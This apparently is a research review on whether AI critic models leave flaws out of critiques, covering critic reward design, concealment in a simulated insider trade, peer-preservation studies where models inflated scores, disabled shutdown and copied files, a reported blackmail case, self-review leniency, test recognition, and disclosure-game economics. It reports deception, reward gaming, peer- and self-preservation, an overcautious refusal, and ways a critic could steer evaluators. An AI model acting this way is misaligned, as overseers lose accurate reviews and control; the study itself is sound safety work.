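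If critics rewarded only for their verdicts give poor reasons, developers could reward the reasons directly. The most obvious way is to reward recall. When Wang, Wang and colleagues did this, their model wrote too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance got worse even as its training reward rose.

They switched to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also scores critiques against human feedback, uses the formula 2M / (a + h), where M is the number of matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the human list. If the human list contains four flaws, a critic that reports two of them and nothing else scores 4/6. One that reports all four along with four claims that aren't on the list gets the same score, 8/12, though an evaluator may care a great deal whether a critic leaves out half the flaws or fills half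 its critique with noise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues turned this score into a reward in a way that leaves even more room for omissions. A critique received a fixed bonus if the model chose the right response and the F1 score exceeded 0.5. Suppose the human critique made five main points and the matching was exact. A model that reported any two and left out the other three would score 4/7, or about 0.57, and receive the whole bonus. If it then added a third comment that wasn't on the list, even a real flaw that the human had missed, its score would fall to exactly 0.5 and it would lose the bonus. This follows from the formula, and they don't report that their model exploited it. Late in long training runs, they did see the model repeat the same criticism to raise its score, so they instructed the model that did the matching to check for repetition. Adding the bonus still generally improved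 the models compared with rewarding the choice alone.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with false criticisms from a model that grades mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs. The grader could therefore earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made its judgement part of the grader's reward. By the second model's assessment, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

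This check works better against invented flaws than against missing ones. If a proof has two fatal errors, either one justifies a 0, so a grader that reports only one can give the correct score for a valid reason and earn full reward. The omission may not matter for a single grade, but someone who fixes the reported error will still have a broken proof.

Rewards can also make a critic too reluctant to point out flaws when no person rates its comments. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic to comment on another model's answers to school mathematics problems. The critic earned a reward if the model's revised answer was correct. It became too conservative. It spoiled fewer correct answers, but didn't become much better at getting wrong ones fixed. When the researchers gave 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, the critic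 became too aggressive and put more correct answers at risk.

Each reward made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for correctly saying whether the original answer was right, then adding the reward for the revised answer. Even small differences in reward can matter. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gave a critic a reward of 0.8 for correctly calling an answer wrong and 0.6 for correctly calling one right. The resulting critic apparently approved fewer of the good answers but was right more often when it approved one.

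Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach critics to leave flaws out. In one study it made them overwhelm the reader with comments, and in another it made them object too readily. Omissions are a particular risk when the reward penalises bad comments and nobody can list the flaws the critic should have reported.

### How far planted flaws help

Planted flaws partly solve this problem, because the contractor knows about at least one flaw before reading the critique and can mark the critique down for leaving it out. The results from CriticGPT suggest that this matters. Contractors agreed more on whether a critique had caught a planted bug than on its other qualities. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automated evaluations by GPT-4.

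In principle, training doesn't need very many planted flaws. In the timing bug example, including the comment lowered a critique's score by 0.4 points on average because raters often rejected it. Now say a contractor planted the bug in some fraction q of the training examples that have one. If that contractor gives 1 point to a critique that reports the bug and takes away 1 point from a critique that omits it, reporting a planted bug improves the score by 2 points. Reporting the bug then raises the average score across all these examples if 2q is greater than 0.4(1 − q), which means q has to be greater than one in six. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a minority of informed raters could reverse the incentive.

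The calculation assumes that the critic treats planted and natural timing bugs alike. McAleese and colleagues trained other models to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did this poorly, but performance improved steadily with size. A critic that could recognise planted bugs might learn to report them reliably and still leave out natural ones that raters find hard to confirm. The study doesn't show that CriticGPT had learned to do this.

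The calculation also has to hold separately for each kind of flaw. If contractors never plant timing bugs, q is zero for timing bugs, and planting thousands of other bugs helps only if the critic generalises from them. CriticGPT did generalise to some extent, since it caught many natural bugs, but the kinds of error it learned to omit were the ones contractors had rarely planted. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, which could produce flaws closer to those models make naturally. Developers would still need to know which kinds were missing from the planted set, and people can't plant a kind of flaw they don't know exists.

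## Do AI models withhold flaws on purpose?

A critic may never mention timing bugs because it lost the habit in training, even if it gains nothing by omitting them. To show that a critic withholds a flaw on purpose, researchers have to find that it reports the flaw when doing so doesn't interfere with its aims, and omits the same flaw when reporting it would. They also have to rule out that the critic failed to find the flaw in the second case.

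Suppose a critic reviews the same program 100 times under neutral instructions and mentions a serious bug in 90 of the reviews (these numbers are invented). The researchers then add a sentence saying the developer will shut the generator down if the program fails, and the critic mentions the bug in only 50. The critic can clearly find this bug, so lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. It may be protecting the generator, but the added sentence may instead have distracted it or made it reluctant to criticise anything. To test this, the researchers can reverse the stakes, so that the generator faces shutdown if the program passes. A critic that is protecting the generator should now mention the bug at least as often as it did under neutral instructions. If it again mentions the bug less often, talk of shutdown is probably affecting it in some other way.

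### Omission, fabrication and plain error

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) classifies misleading outputs from language models partly by how they mislead. Fabrication means producing false content, omission means failing to provide relevant true information, and pragmatic distortion means misleading people with technically true statements. If a program fails under heavy load, a critic that says it copes is fabricating, and one that never mentions load is omitting. A critic that says the program passed every test, when none of the tests involved heavy load, is using pragmatic distortion. True comments about minor flaws can also come close to pragmatic distortion if the evaluator takes them to mean that there are no worse flaws.

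Shi and colleagues call a misleading output behavioural if it is a side effect of training, and strategic if the model selected it to advance an objective. To call it strategic, they require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output on that basis. These criteria don't depend on whether models have intentions in the human sense. A critic that overlooks a bug makes a plain error, while one that has learned from ratings to skip a kind of comment misleads people behaviourally. The boundary between behavioural and strategic cases is blurred, because a weak objective could influence a critique that training had already pushed in the same direction.

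A model could do well on most existing deception benchmarks and still leave serious flaws out of its critiques. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Testing for omission, like measuring recall, requires a list of what the model should have said.

An output can look deceptive even when deception didn't cause it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two flips are independent. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a critic will occasionally leave out a flaw it usually reports. One suspicious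 critique is therefore weak evidence that a critic withholds flaws on purpose, and researchers need many reviews under each condition.

### The simulated insider trade

Much of the evidence on concealment comes from a simulated trading firm. In the original 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an AI investment manager that received a tip about an unannounced merger. It could make trades and had to report them to its manager, Amy. Without being instructed to lie, GPT-4 traded on the tip and avoided disclosing it. The setup is useful for studying omission because the model has just read the tip, so leaving it out of the report is unlikely to be an oversight.

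*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario with seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the organisation or a high risk of detection. Each combination had 100 trials per model. In some runs a single agent did everything, while in others three agents divided the work of gathering information, recommending a strategy, and making and reporting the decision. No prompt told any agent to trade on the tip or conceal it.

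| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed or misrepresented its role in the report, if they traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept concealing it when the manager asked directly, if the report was deceptive | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all of these, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Teams concealed the tip twice as often mainly because they traded on it twice as often. Once a model had traded on the tip, it nearly always concealed the reason, whether or not it was in a team.

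In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had acted on insider information and needed to answer the manager without revealing this, then denied any prior knowledge. This is closer to what Shi and colleagues require than a rate alone would be, because the model's own text connects the misleading answer to a purpose. General honesty training, using examples unrelated to insider trading, reduced the overall rate of persistent concealment in teams from 62% to 30%, and a further stage of training reduced it to 15%.

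These rates don't transfer directly to critics. Onyame and colleagues counted a report as deceptive if it left out the tip or gave a false account of the trade, so their figures combine omission with fabrication. An automated judge labeled the reports and may have made some errors. The models were also hiding their own misconduct, whereas a critic would be hiding a flaw in something it was asked to review.

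### Did the strategy come from the model or the prompt?

Shkolnikov analysed the same trading scenario using two other open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiments measured how strongly each model favoured an answer before it randomly sampled any words, rather than counting the answers it gave. The main question was whether non-public information had reached the trader before the announcement, and answering "no" concealed the tip.

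Both models favoured concealment more when Amy didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. No money was at stake in this comparison, so the chance of misleading Amy apparently affected the answer by itself. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording: 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

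A similar test could work for critics. In some reviews, researchers could tell the critic that the evaluator already knows about the serious flaw. A critic that is only trying to be useful has less reason to mention a flaw the evaluator already knows about. If the critic instead mentioned the flaw more often in those reviews, and left it out when the evaluator was unaware of it, that would be hard to explain unless it was withholding the flaw on purpose.

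Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment protected or forfeited the gains from the trade. When it protected them, telling the model that its objective was to maximise returns made it favour concealment more, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. If the models had been pursuing returns, the same instruction should have made them favour concealment less when it forfeited the gains, but they still favoured it more, by 3 and 4 points. The result is exploratory, because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below the study's standard, but it suggests that a model given a profit-seeking role may conceal things partly because that seems to suit the role.

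The last experiment varied the prompt to find where the strategy of concealment came from. The first version gave the model only its role as a trading system. The second added the objective of preserving the gains and the information that an honest report would lead the firm to reverse the trade. The third also included an instruction to leave out where the information behind the trade came from. This instruction raised the preference for concealment over the second version by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, the increases were 36 and 29 points, after correcting for reasoning that had already stated the answer.

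So for these two models, having a motive to conceal had a very different effect from being told to conceal. A study that puts the strategy in its prompt can't show that the model would have thought of it. But this objection doesn't apply to the results of Onyame and colleagues, whose prompts put pressure on the models without telling them to conceal anything. Shkolnikov argues that in such cases the model may have learned the strategy from its training data, and that no experiment has yet distinguished this from the model having an objective of its own. The distinction matters for claims about whether models have their own objectives, but it matters less to an evaluator, because a critic that learned to conceal from stories about dishonest traders would still leave out the flaw.

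### Critics that grade other models

Some recent experiments give an AI critic a reason to be lenient. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as agents at a fictional company. In one scenario, the critic scored 20 of another model's outputs against a benchmark, and the company would retire that model if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers chose outputs that deserved to fail. The critic also learned how well it had worked with the other model in the past, but it was not told to protect that model.

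All eight models acted to protect the other model in at least some scenarios, and some did so by inflating its scores. This protective behaviour was stronger towards models the critic had worked well with, but it also occurred towards uncooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its notes that marking wrong answers as correct was justified because it would lift the other model above the threshold. The highest rates in the study, above 90%, were for disabling a shutdown mechanism and copying a model's files to another server, so they don't show how often a critic will misgrade work.

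Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly instead, saying that shutting down the other model would be unethical. This is also a failure of oversight, but a much less dangerous one, because the evaluator knows that the review hasn't taken place.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, reran the scenarios with five of the models and found an effect in the same direction in most of them, but its size was less consistent. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they ran it again. The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, the critics protected people and AI systems to a similar extent, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. The critics may have been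 reluctant to cause what looked like serious harm to anyone. Potter and colleagues consider this among several explanations, including role-playing and imitation of the training data.

Other judges are lenient even without any history of collaboration. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about the consequences of the scores. The table gives results for 150 borderline answers to prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The last three columns show the percentage-point change in the share of answers each judge flagged as unsafe.

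| Judge | Flagged with no consequence stated | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to shutdown | High scores lead to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

A drop of 6 points means about nine fewer answers flagged out of 150. The judges flagged more of the same answers when no consequence was stated, so lack of ability isn't a good explanation. But the pattern doesn't look much like an attempt to protect the model. Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of shutdown to have the largest effect, but for all three judges it had a smaller effect than the threat of retraining. They also expected judges to become stricter when high scores would lead to a model being released to millions of users, but the judges became more lenient. The judges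 may have been favouring the model, though the researchers think a trained tendency to avoid conflict is more likely. In most conditions, the judges also wrongly flagged fewer of the clearly safe answers, which suggests a general shift towards calling answers safe.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgements under the altered prompts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. The verdicts changed with the stakes, but without evidence of a plan, the experiment doesn't show that the change was strategic.

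### Models that review their own work

A critic may be a copy of the generator, so it is especially important how it treats its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. They compared each model's rating of an action presented in a new conversation with its rating of the same action presented as something it had just done.

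The models were more lenient in the second situation, particularly towards bad work. On code patches, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch was rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Models scored 0.99 when they reviewed their patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when they reviewed them in a follow-up message, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Another test used insecure code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Models were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own work.

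Telling a model that it had written the code didn't produce the bias by itself. The bias depended mainly on where the code appeared in the conversation, although it was strongest when the model really had written the code. A critic that protected its copies out of loyalty ought to become more lenient when told that it is reviewing a copy's work. Khullar and colleagues think the effect is unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion, and compare it to the way people defend decisions they have already made. The consequence for an evaluator is similar, because the model under-reports problems in its own work, but having a separate copy review the work in a new conversation removes much of the bias.

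### Would a critic have a reason to protect the generator?

The concern about copies is partly about future models that have aims their developers didn't intend. For example, a generator might write a security hole into a program because the hole will be useful to it later. A critic with the same weights may have the same aim and recognise what the hole is for. Because reporting the hole would defeat that aim, the critic might say nothing, which would look like an ordinary miss. The two copies wouldn't need to communicate to do this, and a critic with different weights could behave the same way if it had a similar aim.

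The argument is strongest for flaws that serve an aim the critic shares with its copies. Most bugs are accidents, and a critic has no reason to hide those unless it wants the answer accepted regardless of quality. Copies with the same weights may not share an aim either, since one instructed to find bugs may simply try to find them. If a critic misses more flaws in its copies' work than in other models' work, the reason may be that the copies share its blind spots. To establish that it withholds flaws on purpose, researchers would need to show that it reports the same flaws when it has no stake in the verdict.

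In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven settings and found that two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more apparent concern for the welfare of models from their own family than for others. The researchers stress that they measured behaviour that looks like concern and did not establish its cause. Concern for another model's welfare also needn't extend to hiding its mistakes. Outside a simulation, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions to help one another during the Hugging Face attack, according to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, but Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether regard for each other's welfare drove this.

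However, current models often do report errors made by the same model or a related one. CriticGPT, which belongs to the same family as ChatGPT, was good at finding bugs in ChatGPT's code, and the models in the study by Khullar and colleagues judged their own patches almost perfectly in a new conversation. Neither result is surprising if most current critics have no goal that the flaws would help them achieve.

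Many of the alarming results also come from artificial situations. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of cases when it believed another model was about to replace it (cited in Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*). But according to Kahn, Google DeepMind later found that this kind of scheming almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Even so, the critics in that study read documents that spelled out what a low score would do to a peer, which a reviewer of ordinary code rarely knows.

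On this evidence, nobody has yet observed a critic strategically leaving a known flaw out of an otherwise accurate critique without being prompted to. Models have come close by inflating other models' scores without instructions to do so, and one of them recorded its reason. But an inflated score is a false statement, and the experiments didn't test whether critics would omit known flaws. The insider-trading models did leave out something they knew, but they weren't reviewing anyone's work.

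The lack of an observed case is only mildly reassuring, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kovařík and colleagues describe a run in which Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers in a biology test because it had read in the test documents that a high score would prevent its deployment. It then decided that this looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. A model that recognises a test could also look worse than it is, if it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a story and acts out the expected plot.

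Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. They start from a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and suppose that a misaligned one would misbehave at random in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 tests without a detected failure, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. The same calculation applies to a critic that withholds flaws. But if a misaligned critic can recognise the tests and reports everything it finds in them, it will pass all 1,000, as an honest critic would, so passing them leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%.

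## What can an evaluator infer from a critic's silence?

Even a critic that passes every test may be withholding flaws, so an evaluator has to decide what to infer from a critique that mentions nothing serious. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s with disclosure games, in which an informed sender holds evidence that a receiver would like to see. The sender can't forge evidence but can choose what to show. The receiver knows this and learns from what the sender leaves out as well as from what the sender shows, as *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains.

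### How silence can give a seller away

The best-known result about these games is that, under certain conditions, the receiver learns everything, because the receiver assumes that a silent sender has the worst news. Milgrom and Grossman each published this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose a seller's machine is equally likely to be worth $30, $20 or $10 to buyers. The seller knows the value and has a certificate that proves it. Buyers pay whatever they expect the machine to be worth, and the seller wants the highest price.

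If no seller shows a certificate, buyers learn nothing from silence and pay the average, $20. The seller of a $30 machine would lose $10 this way, so they show the certificate and get $30.

Buyers can now work out that a silent seller's machine is worth either $20 or $10, so they pay $15. The seller of a $20 machine does better by showing the certificate. Only sellers of $10 machines then stay silent, so buyers pay a silent seller $10, and those sellers gain nothing by hiding the value.

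Economists call this process unravelling. It works the same way with 300 levels of quality as with three. In any group of silent sellers whose machines differ in quality, buyers pay a price based on the group's average, so the seller of the best machine is better off disclosing its quality.

### When silence stops being bad news

Unravelling can stop part-way if disclosure costs money. Suppose showing the certificate costs $6. The seller of a $30 machine still shows it and keeps $24. But the seller of a $20 machine would keep only $14, which is less than the $15 that buyers pay for a machine without a certificate. The sellers of the $20 and $10 machines therefore both stay silent, and buyers can't tell their machines apart.

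Some senders also gain nothing by revealing everything. Ali and colleagues give the example of a customer who proves to a monopolist that a product is worth exactly $100 to her and can then expect a price of $100.

Another obstacle, which Dye identified in 1985, is that the sender may have no evidence to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) gives the example of a company that may or may not have news about whether a product in development will sell. The manager announces good news but stays silent about bad news, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

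In the machine example, suppose that 30 of 60 sellers have no certificate and can't prove that they lack one. Their machines are worth $20 on average. Another 10 sellers have a certificate for a $10 machine and hide it, and the other 20 show their certificates. The 40 silent sellers' machines are worth $17.50 on average, so buyers pay that much for them. A seller who hides a bad certificate gains $7.50, at the expense of the sellers who have no certificate.

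Senders can also gain from silence if some receivers are too trusting. Suppose one buyer in three takes silence at face value and pays $20, while the others pay $10. The seller of a $10 machine then gets $13.33 on average by saying nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld information largely acted in line with those beliefs.

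### What a critic cannot prove

These economists weren't writing about AI critics, so applying their models to critics is an extrapolation. An important difference is that the seller of an excellent machine can prove its quality with a certificate, but a critic reviewing an excellent program can't prove that it has no flaws. The critic can prove that a flaw exists by pointing to it, and it can list the checks it made, but the program could still have a flaw that those checks didn't cover.

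Unravelling therefore can't start, because it begins with the best seller coming forward, and a critic has no way to do the same for a flawless answer. The evaluator sees the same silence whether the critic found nothing or found a flaw and hid it.

The meaning of a critic's silence depends on the critic's aim. If the aim is to get the answer accepted, the critic shows no flaws whether or not it found any, so the evaluator learns nothing from its silence. If the aim is to get the answer rejected, the critic reports every flaw it can find, so its silence is good evidence that it found none. This is one argument for using critics that oppose each other.

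An evaluator who doesn't know the critic's aim has to allow for both an honest critic and a dishonest one. Suppose 30% of answers are flawed, and an honest critic catches 90% of them and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are flawed and the critic reports 270 of them. It is silent about the other 730, of which 30 are flawed, so the chance that an answer is flawed when the critic is silent is 30 in 730, or about 4%.

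Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the critic hides every flaw it finds. On average, it reports 216 of the flawed answers instead of 270, and it is silent about 784 answers, of which 84 are flawed. An answer that the critic is silent about therefore has about an 11% chance of being flawed.

| Chance that the critic hides flaws | Silent reviews per 1,000 answers | Flawed answers among them | Chance of a flaw after silence |
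|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 730 | 30 | 4% |
| 10% | 757 | 57 | 8% |
| 20% | 784 | 84 | 11% |
| 50% | 865 | 165 | 19% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

If h is the chance that the critic hides flaws, the chance of a flaw after silence is

(0.03 + 0.27h) / (0.73 + 0.27h).

An evaluator who accepts answers with up to a 10% risk of a flaw can rely on silence only if h is below about 18%.

Making the critic more capable doesn't help much if the evaluator doubts its honesty. If a critic known to be honest caught 99% of flawed answers instead of 90%, the chance of a flaw after its silence would fall from 4% to 0.4%. If there were a 20% chance that the critic hides flaws, the same improvement would reduce the chance of a flaw only from 11% to 8%, because most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that the critic finds and hides.

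In this example, silence never raises the probability of a flaw above the original 30%, which is where it stays if the critic always hides flaws. But in the seller's case, silence proved that the machine was the worst kind. An evaluator who made the same inference here and rejected every answer the critic was silent about would reject many good ones.

An evaluator can learn more from silence if the same critic reviews many answers. An honest critic would be silent on any one answer 73% of the time, but on ten in a row only about 4% of the time. After ten silent reviews, an evaluator who initially saw a 20% chance that the critic hides every flaw should raise that to about 85%. This works only if the evaluator knows roughly how many answers are flawed.

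But a single true complaint would prove that the critic doesn't hide everything. To keep the evaluator's trust, a critic could report minor flaws and hide serious ones. The four true comments about minor flaws from the earlier example could have come from such a critic. If an honest critic wrote them and reported the worst flaws first, any flaw it left out is probably no worse than the mildest one it reported. A critic that wanted the answer accepted could have left out flaws worse than any it reported.

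The flaws a critic hides may also depend on how far its aims differ from the evaluator's. In the model of Hummel and colleagues, a manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests roughly match investors' interests does the opposite. By analogy, a critic with only slightly distorted aims might report the worst flaws and leave out some moderate ones. The analogy is loose, because a manager can prove what the company's prospects are, but a critic that reports a minor flaw can't prove that there is no worse one.

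### Choosing from a large supply of evidence

A critic that reports only minor flaws is selecting evidence rather than staying silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in an experiment. In the paper, concealment means that a sender shows less evidence than allowed, and selection means that the sender fills the available space with the most favourable items from a larger supply.

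Each of the 414 students in the experiment played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new partner each time. In every round there was an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The balls in it carried letters, in these proportions:

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's colour and a random draw of balls, and could show the receiver some of the balls. The receiver estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, and senders earned more for higher ones, whatever the urn's colour. Senders could show one ball in some groups and three in others, and had either exactly that many to choose from, or 10, or 50. Both players knew these numbers.

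How much a ball reveals about the urn depends on how many balls the sender could choose from. If the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. A sender with a yellow urn has at least one A about 65% of the time with 10 balls, and over 99% of the time with 50. If every sender shows their best ball, an A implies a 60% chance of red with 10 balls and about 50% with 50, so with 50 balls even a genuine A gives the receiver almost no information.

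Receivers only partly understood this. When they saw an A, their average guess was 82% if the sender had one ball and 64% if the sender had 50. The table gives results for the last 15 rounds. Farina and colleagues measured overestimates against the best possible response to how senders actually behaved.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls the sender had | Share of the allowed balls shown | Average overestimate (percentage points) | Correlation between guess and colour |
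|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.15 |

When senders had no spare balls, they held back about a third of what they could have shown. When they had plenty to choose from, they filled nearly all the space with favourable balls. Receivers guessed 10 to 15 points too high when they saw no balls, and most of their errors when they saw selected balls were about as large. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

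Showing three balls instead of one helped a lot when the sender had 10 balls, but not when the sender had 50. A sender with a yellow urn and 10 balls has at least three As only about 7% of the time, so seeing three As is strong evidence for red. With 50 balls, the same sender has at least three As 89% of the time. Similarly, a critic reviewing a long program with dozens of minor flaws could fill a list of any reasonable length with them. If the list contained no serious flaws, the evaluator would learn little about whether the program has any.

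A minority of senders gave up money to avoid misleading people. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. When senders could show three balls, this minority made up 9% of those with 10 balls and 17% of those with 50. With 10 balls, they averaged 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Because of them, senders as a group revealed more than the theory predicts, particularly when they had 50 balls. Human senders with the same incentives can therefore differ a lot in honesty, so an evaluator may not be able to judge how far to trust a critic from its incentives alone.

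Farina and colleagues also considered requiring senders to show as many balls as they were allowed to. This would make little difference when senders have a large supply, because they already show the maximum. Even for senders with a single ball, simulations suggested that compulsory disclosure would raise the correlation between guess and colour from 0.32 to 0.34 at most. Similarly, requiring a critic to write at least four comments would not help if it wrote four comments about minor flaws.

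They discuss requiring the sender to report on particular subjects, allowing more evidence, or asking for evidence in a condensed form, and warn that each could backfire. For a critic, required reporting could mean a checklist with separate questions about security, crashes and behaviour under heavy load. A critic that wanted to hide a security hole would then have to make a false statement about security or visibly leave the question unanswered. The false statement would still be hard to disprove at the time, but people could hold it against the critic if the hole were found later. The checklist wouldn't cover kinds of flaw that nobody thought to include.

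Evaluators may find it harder than these students did to account for selection. Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had, so that wrong guesses about this number couldn't explain the results. An evaluator usually doesn't know how many flaws a critic found before it chose which to report.

### Steering the evaluator's own checks

An evaluator who distrusts a critic can check parts of the answer, but seldom has time to check everything. The critic may then influence the verdict by steering what the evaluator checks. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) models this with a buyer who can inspect only one attribute of a product, such as a phone's camera, before deciding whether to buy. The seller knows which attributes are good, always wants a sale, and can claim anything without proof or penalty.

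If the buyer couldn't inspect anything, the seller's message would have no effect, because the seller would say whatever produced the most sales. When the buyer can inspect one attribute, the message can affect which one they inspect. Ball and Gao show that there can be equilibria in which the seller names the best few attributes without revealing how good they are. The buyer inspects one of these at random and buys only if that attribute is good.

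As an invented example, suppose a product has three attributes. Each has an independent 50% chance of being good, and each good attribute is worth $100 to the buyer. The price is $120.

| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Average worth of the product if the inspected attribute is good | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $200 | $40 |
| The two best attributes | 69% | $191 | $49 |
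| The single best attribute | 88% | $171 | $45 |

The seller gains most by naming only the best attribute, because the inspection then fails only if all three attributes are bad. The buyer also does better than with no message, because a failed inspection now shows that the whole product is worthless, and a buyer who understands the seller's strategy gives less weight to a successful one.

A buyer who treats the inspected attribute as a random sample can lose money. Suppose the price is $180. After a good result, this buyer estimates that the product is worth $200 and buys it, but it is worth only $171 on average. A buyer who didn't make this mistake wouldn't buy based on that inspection.

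A critic with the goal of getting a program accepted could steer an evaluator in a similar way without writing anything false. It might raise a reasonable question about how the program handles empty lists after determining that the program handles them correctly. The evaluator would run the test, see it pass and become more confident in the program. GPT-4's lists of research questions, described earlier, led people's checks away from errors even though the model had no apparent aim of misleading them.

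Evaluators can partly protect themselves by checking a few places the critic didn't mention. They have more reason to do so than the buyer in this example, where every attribute matters equally. In a program, one serious flaw can outweigh any number of parts that work.

### Language models as senders

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how language models behave when they can omit or invent information. In its game, one model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver. The sender knows the true values of 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver has tools that can verify half of them, but it gets only two to eight checks, depending on the version of the game. It then estimates every attribute, including those the sender didn't mention.

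The sender's payoff rises when the receiver estimates some attributes accurately and when it overestimates others. The sender's payoff falls with each claim it makes, and falls further if a check exposes a lie. The receiver's payoff rises with the accuracy of its estimates and falls with each check it makes. Mahmud and colleagues tested five models in both roles, with 90 games for each pairing at each game size.

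To see how verification affects the sender, they then reran the game with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In one version, Grok could make any claim without penalty and the receiver couldn't verify any of them. Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. In another, the receiver automatically saw the true value of any attribute that Grok mentioned. Grok largely stopped fabricating, but it omitted more and disclosed mainly the favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were still the most accurate in this version, and they were the least accurate when it couldn't verify anything. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it fits the theory. If developers make it easier to catch a critic's false statements, a critic with an aim of its own may turn to omission, though the evaluator may still be better off.

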